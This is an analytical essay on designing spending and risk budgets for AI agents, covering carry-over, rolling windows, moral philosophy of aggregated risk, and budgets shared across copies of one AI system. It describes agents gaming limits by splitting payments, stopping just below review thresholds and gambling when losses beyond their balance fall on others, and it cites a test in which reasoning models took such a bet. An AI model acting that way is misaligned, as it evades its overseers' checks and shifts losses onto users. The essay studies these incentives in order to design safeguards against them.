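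The surge alone would not prove waste, because an agency that sensibly keeps a reserve for emergencies will have money left in a year without any, and may have useful things to spend it on. The lower ratings are better evidence, though they cover only information technology. Difficult projects may also take longer to approve and so tend to start late in the year, which could explain some of the gap in ratings.

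Rushing to use up a limit before it expires is worse when the limit applies to harm than when it applies to spending. An agency that rushes its spending at least gets something for money it would otherwise have lost. If a factory has emitted less than its annual limit by December, the air is cleaner as a result, and nobody gains if the factory emits the rest.

One remedy is **carry-over**, which lets the agent keep what it doesn't use. Suppose the best purchase available today brings $0.50 of benefit per dollar spent, while a dollar kept until next month would bring $2. The agent buys today if unspent money expires, but waits if it can keep all of it. Even if it can keep only half, each dollar it saves today brings $1 of benefit next month, so it still waits. Liebman and Mahoney also analyse the gains from letting agencies carry unused funds into the next year.

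The drawback of carry-over is that large balances can build up. With a limit of 1,000 dollars a day and unlimited carry-over, an assistant that spends nothing for nine days can spend 10,000 dollars on the tenth, and so can anyone who takes control of it that day. If the designer lets the assistant carry over at most 500 dollars, it can never spend more than 1,500 in a day, but it again has a reason to rush to spend once it has saved 500.

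With a **rolling window**, unused budget doesn't all expire on a fixed date. If the cap is 3,000 dollars in any 30 days and the assistant has spent 2,000 in the past 30, it can spend 1,000 today. If it doesn't, it can still spend at least 1,000 tomorrow. A rolling window also prevents the assistant from spending up to the cap just before a reset and again just after, but one 3,000-dollar purchase blocks all others for 30 days.

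### Waiting for the reset

An agent that has almost used up its allowance has the opposite incentive, which is to delay spending. Suppose the assistant has 100 dollars left in its monthly budget on the 29th when a pipe starts to leak, and a plumber would charge 300 dollars. The assistant waits until the budget resets on the 1st, and by then the water has done 2,000 dollars of damage. The user set the limit to save money, but keeping to it cost them more than the repair would have.

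Some limits are meant to make an agent wait. If a pollutant disperses within a day, postponing a release until tomorrow keeps the concentration low. But under the linear model, the harm from a radiation dose doesn't fade, so moving a job from 31 December to 1 January changes only the year in which the employer records the dose. A limit's time window therefore works best if its length matches the time the harm takes to fade.

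The designer can let the agent borrow from the next period. For the leak, the assistant would take 200 dollars from next month's budget. Someone must approve the loan, or the designer must at least cap borrowing, because an agent that could borrow freely every month would have no effective limit. Borrowing also leaves less for next month's emergencies.

### Nothing left to lose

Suppose an agent has 1 unit left, and it can take an even bet that gains 5 units or loses 20. If the agent loses, it can give up only the 1 unit it has, and other people bear the remaining 19. To the agent the bet is worth

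$$\tfrac12 \times 5 - \tfrac12 \times 1 = +2 ,$$

but its true value is

$$\tfrac12 \times 5 - \tfrac12 \times 20 = -7.5 .$$

An agent with a balance of *b* units, where *b* is at most 20, values the bet at (5 − *b*)/2. It therefore favors the bet when its balance is below 5 units, and more strongly as the balance falls.

A strict balance check would refuse this bet, because the possible loss of 20 exceeds the balance of 1. The danger arises when the check uses an average or an underestimate, or when running out only means the agent has to stop.

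*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents in that last position. In its model, each result adds to the agent's budget or reduces it, and the agent must stop when the budget reaches zero. Losses beyond the budget don't count for the agent. The agent maximises its expected total reward over a fixed number of rounds and has no built-in preference for risk or safety.

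The main example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's satisfaction. The user leaves if satisfaction falls to zero. In each round the assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extreme one.

| Choice | Possible results | True average | Average the agent counts, with 10 points left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90 percent: +10; 10 percent: −20 | 7 | 8 |
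| Extreme answer | 95 percent: +10; 5 percent: −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

With one round left and a budget of 10, the assistant gives the extreme answer, although the moderate one is better for the user. A loss of 100 and a loss of 20 would both reduce the assistant's budget by 10, so it picks the answer with the smaller chance of a loss.

The number of rounds left also matters, because an agent that has to stop loses its future rewards. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that a low budget can make an agent gamble when the end is near and act too cautiously when it is far away. An overly cautious assistant keeps asking for more detail, which earns 1 point a round instead of 7. With a large enough budget, the agent chooses the action with the best true average, and the budget it needs for this shrinks as the end approaches. The gambling may stop only when the end is very far away. In the example, the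 agent gives up the risky answer only when the horizon increases from 100 rounds to 200.

A heavier penalty for the worst result has no effect here. If the penalty rises from 100 to 1,000, the true average of the extreme answer falls to −40.5, but an assistant with 10 points left still values it at 9. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the designer has to reward safe results instead. In the last round, a bonus of more than 8 points for the neutral result would make asking for more detail the best choice, because the extreme answer never leads to the neutral result. A bonus can't promote the moderate answer in the same way, because the moderate and extreme answers share the same good result and the bonus would reward both.

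They assume that the designer sees results but not actions. A one-step check examines the proposed action and can block that action if it detects the danger.

A small test suggests that language models can work out this incentive. Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave five models from 2024 and 2025 a budget of 1 dollar and a choice between a certain gain of 1 dollar and an even chance of gaining or losing 10. The game ended if the money ran out. With ten rounds to play, all five chose the certain gain. With three rounds, starting with the bet gives the highest expected final wealth, 6.875 dollars, compared with 6.50 for starting with the certain gain. The three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) took the bet when told to think as long as they needed, and the certain gain when told to answer quickly. The two models without extended reasoning chose the certain gain.

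OpenAI's o3 explained that the bet was attractive because its losses stopped at zero, while Claude gave only a vague reason. Jarne Ornia and colleagues do not treat the test as statistical evidence. The prompt also told the models to maximise expected returns, so the test doesn't show how often an agent at work would gamble with other people's money.

The strict balance check blocks such gambles, but it also blocks useful actions with a tiny chance of a large loss. Alternatively, a person can take over decisions before the balance runs low. For the bet of +5 or −20, the person would take over at 5 units, but a bet of +50 or −200 would attract an agent that still has 49 units. The right takeover point depends on the largest gamble available, which the designer may not know.

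### Harm outside the measure

After the Clean Air Act of 1970, many American power plants built taller chimneys. Monitors near a plant then recorded less sulphur dioxide, because the wind carried the smoke further before it came down. The plant emitted as much as before, and people further downwind breathed more of it. Since 1977, American law has given plants no credit for chimney height beyond what good engineering requires.

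The remedy is to measure pollution closer to the source, as it leaves the chimney. That requires instruments at every plant, and regulators still need the monitors on the ground because they can't tell from emissions alone how much pollution people breathe. For the payments assistant, the equivalent would be to count the full price of a contract on the day it signs, not just the first monthly payment.

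Harm can also escape a check that judges each action on its own, because it can accumulate over steps that each look harmless (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *DreamGuard*).

Even a well-chosen measure fails if the party subject to the limit controls the readings, as happened with the covered dosimeters at Fukushima and JPMorgan's new risk model. Someone else should take the measurement, or at least check a sample of readings against an independent source. This costs money and can cause delays, and the outsider may understand the activity less well than the people doing the work.

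### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it helps against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Linking related actions | Splitting | False alarms, and a shared record of everyone's actions |
| Rolling window | Haste and bursts around a reset | A dated record; one large action can block the whole window |
| Carry-over | Haste | Large balances can build up |
| Buffer | Damage from overshoots and failed gambles | Part of the limit goes unused |
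| Review that tightens as the balance falls | Gambling on a low balance | Reviewers' time, and delays late in the period |
| Measurement outside the agent's control | Moved harm and false readings | Extra instruments and staff |

A buffer reduces the damage from a gamble but doesn't make the gamble less attractive to the agent. Suppose the agent has 1 unit left under its internal limit, and the real limit is 5 units higher. If it loses 20 units, the buffer absorbs 5 and other people bear 14 instead of 19. But the agent counts only the 1 unit as its loss, so it still values the gamble at +2. A designer who relies on a buffer therefore also needs a check that detects such gambles.

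None of these remedies prevents an agent from diluting its error rate with easy cases, because every action in the record is genuine.

### Whether tightening only moves the edge

If a user limits an assistant's payments to 1,000 dollars a day and starts reviewing them once the day's total passes 800 dollars, the assistant has a reason to stop at 799 instead of just below 1,000.

Lowering the limit can still help. If the approval threshold for single payments falls from 500 dollars to 100, buying the 1,200-dollar laptop without approval takes at least 12 payments instead of three. Twelve payments to the same seller are easier to notice. However, the user then has to approve every ordinary purchase above 100 dollars.

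Certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico must now report cash transactions of $1,000 or more (Blankenship, 2026, *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*). The US Treasury is considering higher thresholds for banks, and may take into account how long a bank has known a customer (PYMNTS, 2026, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*). Lowering thresholds in only a few places limits the extra reports to areas where the authorities expect them to be useful, but it also gives people a reason to take their cash elsewhere.

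If review tightens gradually, the assistant gains almost nothing by stopping just below a threshold. Suppose the daily limit is 1,000 dollars and the chance of a review equals the share of the limit that the assistant will have used after the payment. A payment that brings the total to 790 dollars then has a 79 percent chance of review, and one that brings it to 810 has an 81 percent chance. But the user has to review more payments. If the assistant makes 20 payments of 50 dollars, the user reviews 10.5 of them on average, compared with four under a rule that requires review of every payment taking the total above 800.

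Gradual tightening creates a new incentive to make doubtful payments early. The first 50-dollar payment of the day has only a 5 percent chance of review, while the last is certain to be reviewed. A minimum review chance of 20 percent for every payment reduces this advantage and raises the average number of reviews only from 10.5 to 10.8.

Splitting a payment doesn't help the assistant avoid this kind of review. Without the minimum, a 400-dollar payment at the start of the day has a 40 percent chance of review. Splitting it into eight 50-dollar payments raises the chance that the user reviews at least one to 88 percent. The user still has to see the other payments to recognise that they belong together.

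## Whether acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one

A check that links several payments treats them as one action, even if each would be acceptable on its own. A limit on total risk does the same, so it can forbid a set of actions that are each permissible. Philosophers disagree about whether that makes sense. Their answers matter to the designer of such a limit, who has to decide whether an agent's past risks should restrict what it does next and whose risks to add together.

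### The two skiers

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) contains the best-known version of the problem. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on separate paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people. A sniper can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. If that skier intends to kill, the sniper may shoot. If the skier doesn't know about the danger, the skier is innocent, and the moral theory under discussion forbids killing an innocent person whatever the benefit.

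The sniper can't tell whether either skier is innocent. Suppose each skier has a 6 percent chance of being innocent, independently of the other, and the theory permits a risk of up to 10 percent. The theory then permits each shot on its own, but the chance that at least one of the two skiers is innocent is 1 − 0.94² = 11.64 percent, which is over the limit.

The contradiction depends on four premises:

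1. Killing an innocent person is wrong, however much good it does.
2. Risking an innocent person's death is permissible if the risk is below a fixed threshold and the benefit is large enough.
3. The threshold also applies to several acts taken together, using the chance that at least one of them kills an innocent person.
4. If each of two acts is permissible whether or not the agent does the other, then doing both is permissible.

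By the second premise, the sniper may fire each shot. By the fourth, the sniper may therefore fire both, but the third forbids this.

Someone who accepts the absolute ban on killing can't easily avoid setting a threshold for how likely a death must be before the ban applies. Without a threshold, the ban would either cover every risk of killing, which would rule out driving a friend to the airport, or cover only acts that are certain to kill, in which case it would almost never apply, because almost nothing is certain.

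The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a variant in which dropping the third premise and judging each shot separately gives an awkward result. In this variant, the sniper can hit both skiers with one bullet. That single act carries a risk of 11.64 percent, so the theory forbids it, yet the theory permits the same two killings with two bullets.

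### Keeping a running total of risk

Another reply is that the first shot uses up part of the sniper's allowance. After a 6 percent risk, only about 4.3 percent is left, so the second shot is no longer permissible. Keeping a running balance like this changes the second premise, because whether a risk is acceptable then depends on the risks the agent has already taken.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that this reply fails once there are many acts. Suppose courts convict only if the chance that the defendant is innocent is below 0.01 percent, a thousandth of the 10 percent threshold. If each conviction carries a risk of about 0.01 percent, the chance that at least one convicted person is innocent passes 10 percent with the 1,054th conviction. The courts would then have to stop convicting or demand ever stronger proof.

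Counting each jury's risks separately creates a different problem, because two defendants facing the same evidence could get different verdicts depending on what their juries did in other trials. With a threshold of 5 percent, a new jury could convict on 95 percent certainty, but a jury that had already convicted someone with a 4 percent chance of innocence would need about 99 percent.

This objection is strong against a running total as an account of what makes a conviction right or wrong, but weaker against a limit that a designer adopts for practical reasons, such as the possibility that an agent's risk estimates are all too low. Anyone whose request an agent refuses because of what it did for others could still make the defendant's complaint.

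Huemer's fourth premise covers only acts that are each permissible whether or not the other is performed. This excludes the case of a bomb technician who may cut the red wire or the blue wire but would set off the bomb by cutting both, since cutting either wire is permissible only if the other is left uncut. The premise does cover the skiers, because neither shot changes what the other does.

The problem extends beyond bans on killing to any view that ranks one kind of value above any amount of another. Suppose a donor believes that a great work of art outweighs any amount of modest help to the poor, as long as its probability is above a threshold. Two artists each need $10,000, and each one's chance of producing a masterpiece is just below the threshold. If the donor considers each gift separately, both should go to the poor, but if the donor considers them together, the chance of at least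 one masterpiece is above the threshold, so the $20,000 should go to the artists.

### Risks to different people

In *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) reject the third premise. They argue that the threshold view avoids the contradiction if the ban on killing rests on what each individual can object to. Each skier can object only to their own 6 percent risk of dying while innocent, because nobody faces the combined risk of 11.64 percent. On this view, the sniper may shoot both skiers, with one bullet or two. Courts may also keep convicting defendants, because the standard of proof protects each defendant separately.

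The contradiction returns if both risks fall on the same person. If a court convicts someone of two unrelated crimes, and each conviction has a 6 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that the person is wrongly punished at least once is 11.64 percent. Huemer grants that such cases are rarer and raises a different objection, in which a soldier can end a just war in three ways, each of which would save many times more lives than it would take. The threshold is again 10 percent per person.

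| Tactic | Highest risk to any one innocent person | Expected innocent deaths | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a civilian | 10.1 percent | 0.101 | Forbidden |
| Bomb a building with 500 people, either all civilians or all fighters | 10 percent | 50 | Permissible |
| Destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million civilians | 10 percent | 1,000,000 | Permissible |

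If only the first and last tactics were available, the soldier would have to destroy a city. Radiation protection avoids a similar result by putting a price on the total dose as well as limiting each worker's share. A price on expected deaths would help here, since it would lead the soldier to choose the building over the city. But an absolute limit for each person would still forbid shooting the brother, which is by far the least harmful choice.

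### Judging each choice on its own

Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, first uses stochastic dominance to try to explain where a threshold could come from, since 10 percent looks no better justified than 9 or 11. One option dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely. Choosing the dominated option is hard to defend.

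Suppose someone wants to go to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Keeping a real promise ranks above any pleasure, and breaking one ranks below any pleasure. If they made no promise, going to the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5.

- If the chance of a promise is 50 percent, painting has a 50 percent chance of a value of at least 20, the same as the game. It is certain to be worth at least 5, while the game has only a 50 percent chance of that. Painting dominates.
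- If the chance is 49 percent, the game has a 51 percent chance of a value of at least 20 and painting has only 49 percent. Painting no longer dominates.

The threshold of 50 percent follows from the ranking alone. It is too lax for serious wrongs, because it would not stop a judge from punishing someone who has a 49 percent chance of being innocent. Tarsney treats it as a minimum that stricter principles could add to.

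Tarsney responds to the skiers case by applying the threshold only to single choices. A combination of choices gets no separate risk test, and whether it is acceptable follows from whether its parts are. Tarsney therefore rejects the third premise, as Aboodi and colleagues do, but for a different reason. On this view, a sniper who can hit both skiers with one bullet still makes two choices, because the sniper controls separately whether each skier dies.

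The problem appears when the only available shot kills both. The sniper then has one choice, with a risk of 11.64 percent, and must let twenty people die. Whether the sniper may kill both with one bullet therefore depends on whether separate shots were possible. A software check built on this principle would have a similar flaw. It might let an agent send two risky messages separately, but refuse the same messages if the software can only send them as a batch.

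Tarsney argues that anyone with an absolute ban has to accept some cost of this kind. The argument starts from a 1 percent risk of killing one innocent person in order to save ten, and proceeds by small changes:

1. If one person may take this risk, a thousand people may each take it separately. The chance that at least one innocent person dies is then about 99.996 percent.
2. If a thousand people may do so, one person may take all thousand risks over a lifetime.
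3. That person may then take them all at once, by pressing a thousand buttons, or one button with the same effect.
4. The person may still press that button if it is the only one, so that there is a single choice.
5. The person may also press it if the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die.
6. Finally, knowing the names of the ten makes no difference.

The sequence ends with the deliberate killing of ten known innocent people to save 10,000, which the absolute ban forbids. Tarsney would stop at the fourth step. A running balance stops at the second, because it gives each person a lifetime allowance of moral risk. Tarsney finds that implausible, since it could forbid one person a risk that it allows another, only because the first has used more of their allowance.

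### Which absolute bans survive

In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach proves that the problem defeats some absolutist theories but not others. A satisfactory theory must reach a verdict on every act, permit some risks and forbid others, and treat the same acts alike whether they are described separately or together. If two options do equal good, it must permit only the less wrongful one.

A theory that judges each act only by its own possible results cannot meet these conditions. Such a theory needs a fixed threshold, and permissible risks can add up to a risk that would be forbidden if the acts were described as one. The proof also assumes that one act's moral features don't change the weight of another's. A fixed threshold also fails when every option exceeds it. If an agent must choose between a 20 percent and a 30 percent risk of killing someone, with equal benefits, the theory forbids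 both and gives no reason to prefer the smaller risk.

Theories that compare acts with their alternatives can meet all the conditions. One type ranks options by expected wrongdoing and uses benefits only to break ties. This keeps the ban absolute, but it means that even the slightest reduction in the risk of wrongdoing outweighs any benefit.

The other type caps the value of doing good. Suppose killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000, while saving any number of people is worth less than 100. Killing an innocent person for certain is then never justified, but taking a 6 percent risk of doing so, which counts as −60, can be. Suppose also that saving ten people is worth 70 and saving twenty is worth 91.

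- One shot is worth 70 − 60 = +10, so the sniper may fire it.
- Both shots together are worth 91 − 120 = −29, so the sniper may not fire both.

After the first shot, the second adds only 21 of benefit against 60 of expected wrong. Whether either shot is permissible depends on the other, so the fourth premise doesn't apply and the contradiction disappears. On this theory, the second premise is false because no fixed threshold determines whether a shot is permissible.

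The drawback is that the second group of ten people counts for less than a third as much as the first. Lee-Stronach defends the ceiling by arguing that the moral value of doing good can depend on not doing wrong. If a society tortures a child to make everyone else happy, their happiness may do little to justify the torture. This explains why benefits gained through wrongdoing should count for less, but it is less clear why ten lives should count for less once the sniper has saved ten others.

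*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes absolute bans for AI systems as a safeguard against badly chosen goals, because an AI that concludes it should kill millions of people is much more likely to have the wrong goals than to be right. To allow everyday risks, the system rounds the expected amount of wrongdoing. If it rounds expected killings to the nearest 0.2, a 6 percent risk of killing one person counts as zero, while a 0.1 percent risk of killing a billion people counts as a million.

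Rounding small risks down to zero brings back the skiers' problem. An agent could replace a certain killing with twenty acts that each have a 5 percent chance of killing, and each risk would round to zero. Barrington suggests rounding more finely for an agent that has already taken risks, which amounts to keeping a running balance of its risks.

Huemer's own solution is to give up the first premise. If avoiding a killing is as important as saving 1,000 lives, then a 6 percent risk of killing requires a benefit of at least 60 lives, and two such risks require 120. Because this rule weighs harm against benefit at a fixed rate, any two independent acts that each pass also pass together. The sniper could shoot a skier to save ten people only if the chance that the skier was innocent were below 1 percent, but killing a skier known to be innocent would be justified if it saved more than 1,000 people.

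### Refusing one bet and accepting a hundred

Repetition can also make an unattractive risk attractive. Around 1960 the economist Paul Samuelson offered a colleague a coin-toss bet in which he would either win $200 or lose $100. According to The Economist's *When does the case for long-term investment make sense?*, the colleague refused because the loss would hurt more than the gain would please, but said he would happily take a hundred such bets.

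A hundred bets gain 5,000 dollars on average. They lose money overall only if the colleague wins 33 or fewer of them, which has a probability of about 0.04 percent.

Samuelson (1963), in *Risk and Uncertainty*, called this reasoning a fallacy. Suppose the colleague would refuse a single bet however much he had won or lost so far. After 99 bets he would refuse the last one, so 99 bets are better for him than 100. The same argument applies to 98 bets over 99, and so on down to none. Taking 100 bets instead of one also raises the largest possible loss from 100 dollars to 10,000, even though the average result per bet becomes more predictable.

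The argument depends on the colleague refusing the bet at every level of wealth he might reach. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, notes that Ross and others found exceptions where someone who maximises expected utility rejects one bet but accepts a large enough number of them.

The examples of the bet and the skiers lead to opposite conclusions because they use different measures. Repetition raises the chance of at least one bad result, so a limit on that chance becomes harder to meet as actions accumulate. But if each action is worthwhile on average and the results are independent, repetition also makes it more likely that the good results outweigh the bad.

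### Acting for one user or for everyone

The right attitude to risk for an AI agent may depend on whose choice it is making. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the moral proxy problem. A self-driving car might act for its owner, who faces a dangerous situation perhaps once in a lifetime, or for the manufacturer or regulator, whose decision applies to thousands of such situations at once.

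Suppose a rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50 percent chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Choosing the second saves more people on average (1.5), but Thoma argues that a human coordinator could reasonably choose the first to avoid the risk of saving nobody.

Suppose a designer sets the rule for a hundred such cases. Always choosing the first accident saves exactly 100 people, while always choosing the second saves 150 on average. The arithmetic is the same as in Samuelson's bet, so the chance that the second rule saves fewer than 100 is also 0.04 percent. The cautious choice seems reasonable in one case, but over a hundred cases it would almost certainly save fewer people.

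The same happens when a car can either stay in its lane, which has a 0.3 percent chance of killing one pedestrian, or change lanes, which has a 0.1 percent chance of killing two people in another car. Many drivers would stay in their lane to avoid any chance of killing two people. Over 100,000 such situations, staying would kill 300 people on average and changing lanes would kill 200.

Samuelson could accuse his colleague of inconsistency because the colleague held both attitudes. Here the user and the designer are different people making different decisions, so neither is inconsistent, but the software can follow only one of them.

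Thoma sees a case for letting users choose how cautious their agent is, because they have to live with what it does and reasonable people differ about risk. But a designer who respects each user's caution knowingly accepts more deaths. If the designer overrules it, users may feel responsible for choices they would never have made. In a shorter article, Thoma suggests that whether designers should defer to users may depend on the context.

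The designer's case for ignoring risk aversion assumes the results are independent. Suppose every rescue centre runs the same software, which puts the chance of saving three people at 50 percent when it is really 30 percent. The centres would save 90 people on average instead of 100. All the copies make the same mistake, so repetition makes the loss more certain instead of averaging it out.

### Budgets across copies of one AI system

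A company that runs many copies of an AI system is more like the designer than a single jury. It chooses how every copy behaves, so it can't treat the risks they create as if strangers had created them. If each conversation has a one in ten million chance of contributing to a serious harm, nobody would notice the risk in any one of them. But over a billion conversations, the expected number of serious harms is 100.

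The company could give each copy its own budget. If a copy handles 1,000 conversations, a budget of one in 10,000 covers the risk, and the copies don't need to communicate. But a million copies that all keep to this budget still cause 100 expected harms, so separate budgets limit the total only if the company also limits the number of copies. If one copy refuses a user, the user can also try another.

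A shared budget limits the total if the system deducts each conversation's predicted risk, whether or not harm follows. If the company permits one expected harm in total, the budget runs out after ten million conversations and the system must refuse the other 990 million. Early users get help that later users with identical requests don't, as with Huemer's juries. Someone could also exhaust the budget on purpose by sending risky requests.

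The third option is to choose one response for everyone who might send the same request. Suppose a million people ask how to handle a dangerous chemical. An answer would save each of them an hour, but one of them would use it to kill someone. The risk in each conversation is one in a million, so a copy of the agent that considers only its own conversation may round it to zero. A policy of answering everyone would save a million hours, or about 114 years, but lead to one expected death.

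If harm has a fixed weight and the estimates are right, judging a single request gives the same verdict as judging a policy for a million such requests, because multiplying the benefit and the harm by a million doesn't change which is larger. The policy view helps because it makes tiny risks easier to notice. It also suits a copy of the agent, which usually can't tell which of the million people it is talking to. And it treats identical requests alike, which a shared harm budget does not.

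Anthropic's constitution for its general-access Claude models relies on judgement more than on fixed rules. Fortune (2026) reports that the company published it in January and wants its models to apply broad principles to new situations instead of following specific rules mechanically. Such judgement still works much like a policy, because copies of the same model will tend to judge the same message in the same way. A misjudgement in one conversation is therefore likely to recur in many others.

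A policy doesn't limit total harm, because the number of requests can grow and many separate policies can each add a little harm. A company could also keep a running total of predicted risk across all its policies. If the total rose faster than expected, the company would review its policies for everyone instead of refusing whoever asked next.

Policies also raise a question of fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Sven Ove Hansson's proposal that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A policy of answering benefits most people who ask about the chemical, but the person whom the murderer kills may never have used the AI system.

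### Copies and agents that share a resource

Copies that reason alike can have trouble sharing a budget even if they all try to stay within it. Suppose the budget has room for 100 more risky actions and 1,000 copies check it at the same moment. If they all reason the same way, either all of them act or none do. Each copy could instead act with a probability of one in ten. That gives 100 actions on average, but the number would typically vary by about nine or ten. This meets a limit on the expected number of actions but not a hard cap.

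An experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows how a small difference between agents can help. Groups of nine agents had to divide their requests between shared resources, and could complete up to eight jobs. The researchers gave the agents no numbers, gave them all the same number, or gave each one a different number.

| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
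|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 6.00 jobs | 5.12 jobs | 7.25 jobs |
| Gemini | 5.04 jobs | 5.50 jobs | 7.25 jobs |

Agents made almost the same total number of requests for one resource, labelled A, with shared numbers as with different ones. Different numbers seem to have helped by spreading those requests more evenly across the groups. They didn't help agents running on Haiku, because those agents chose A in every condition.

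A coordinator can also divide a resource, since it sees everyone's needs. In *Worse Together* (2026), Paliskara and colleagues compared giving each user a separate agent with using a single coordinator for everyone, in four simulated environments. Separate agents often did worse, but the size and even the direction of the gap depended on the model, the environment and any mitigations used. The causes included agents that gradually stopped taking part, unfinished work, and requests that never reached the agent or did not influence it.

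These results concern how well groups perform, not whether they stay within a harm limit, but they suggest that separate agents may not manage a shared budget well without help. In controlled settings, a team leader or extra guidance could restore performance. Paliskara and colleagues warn that shared workspaces may have neither, for example when several researchers' agents use the same computing budget.
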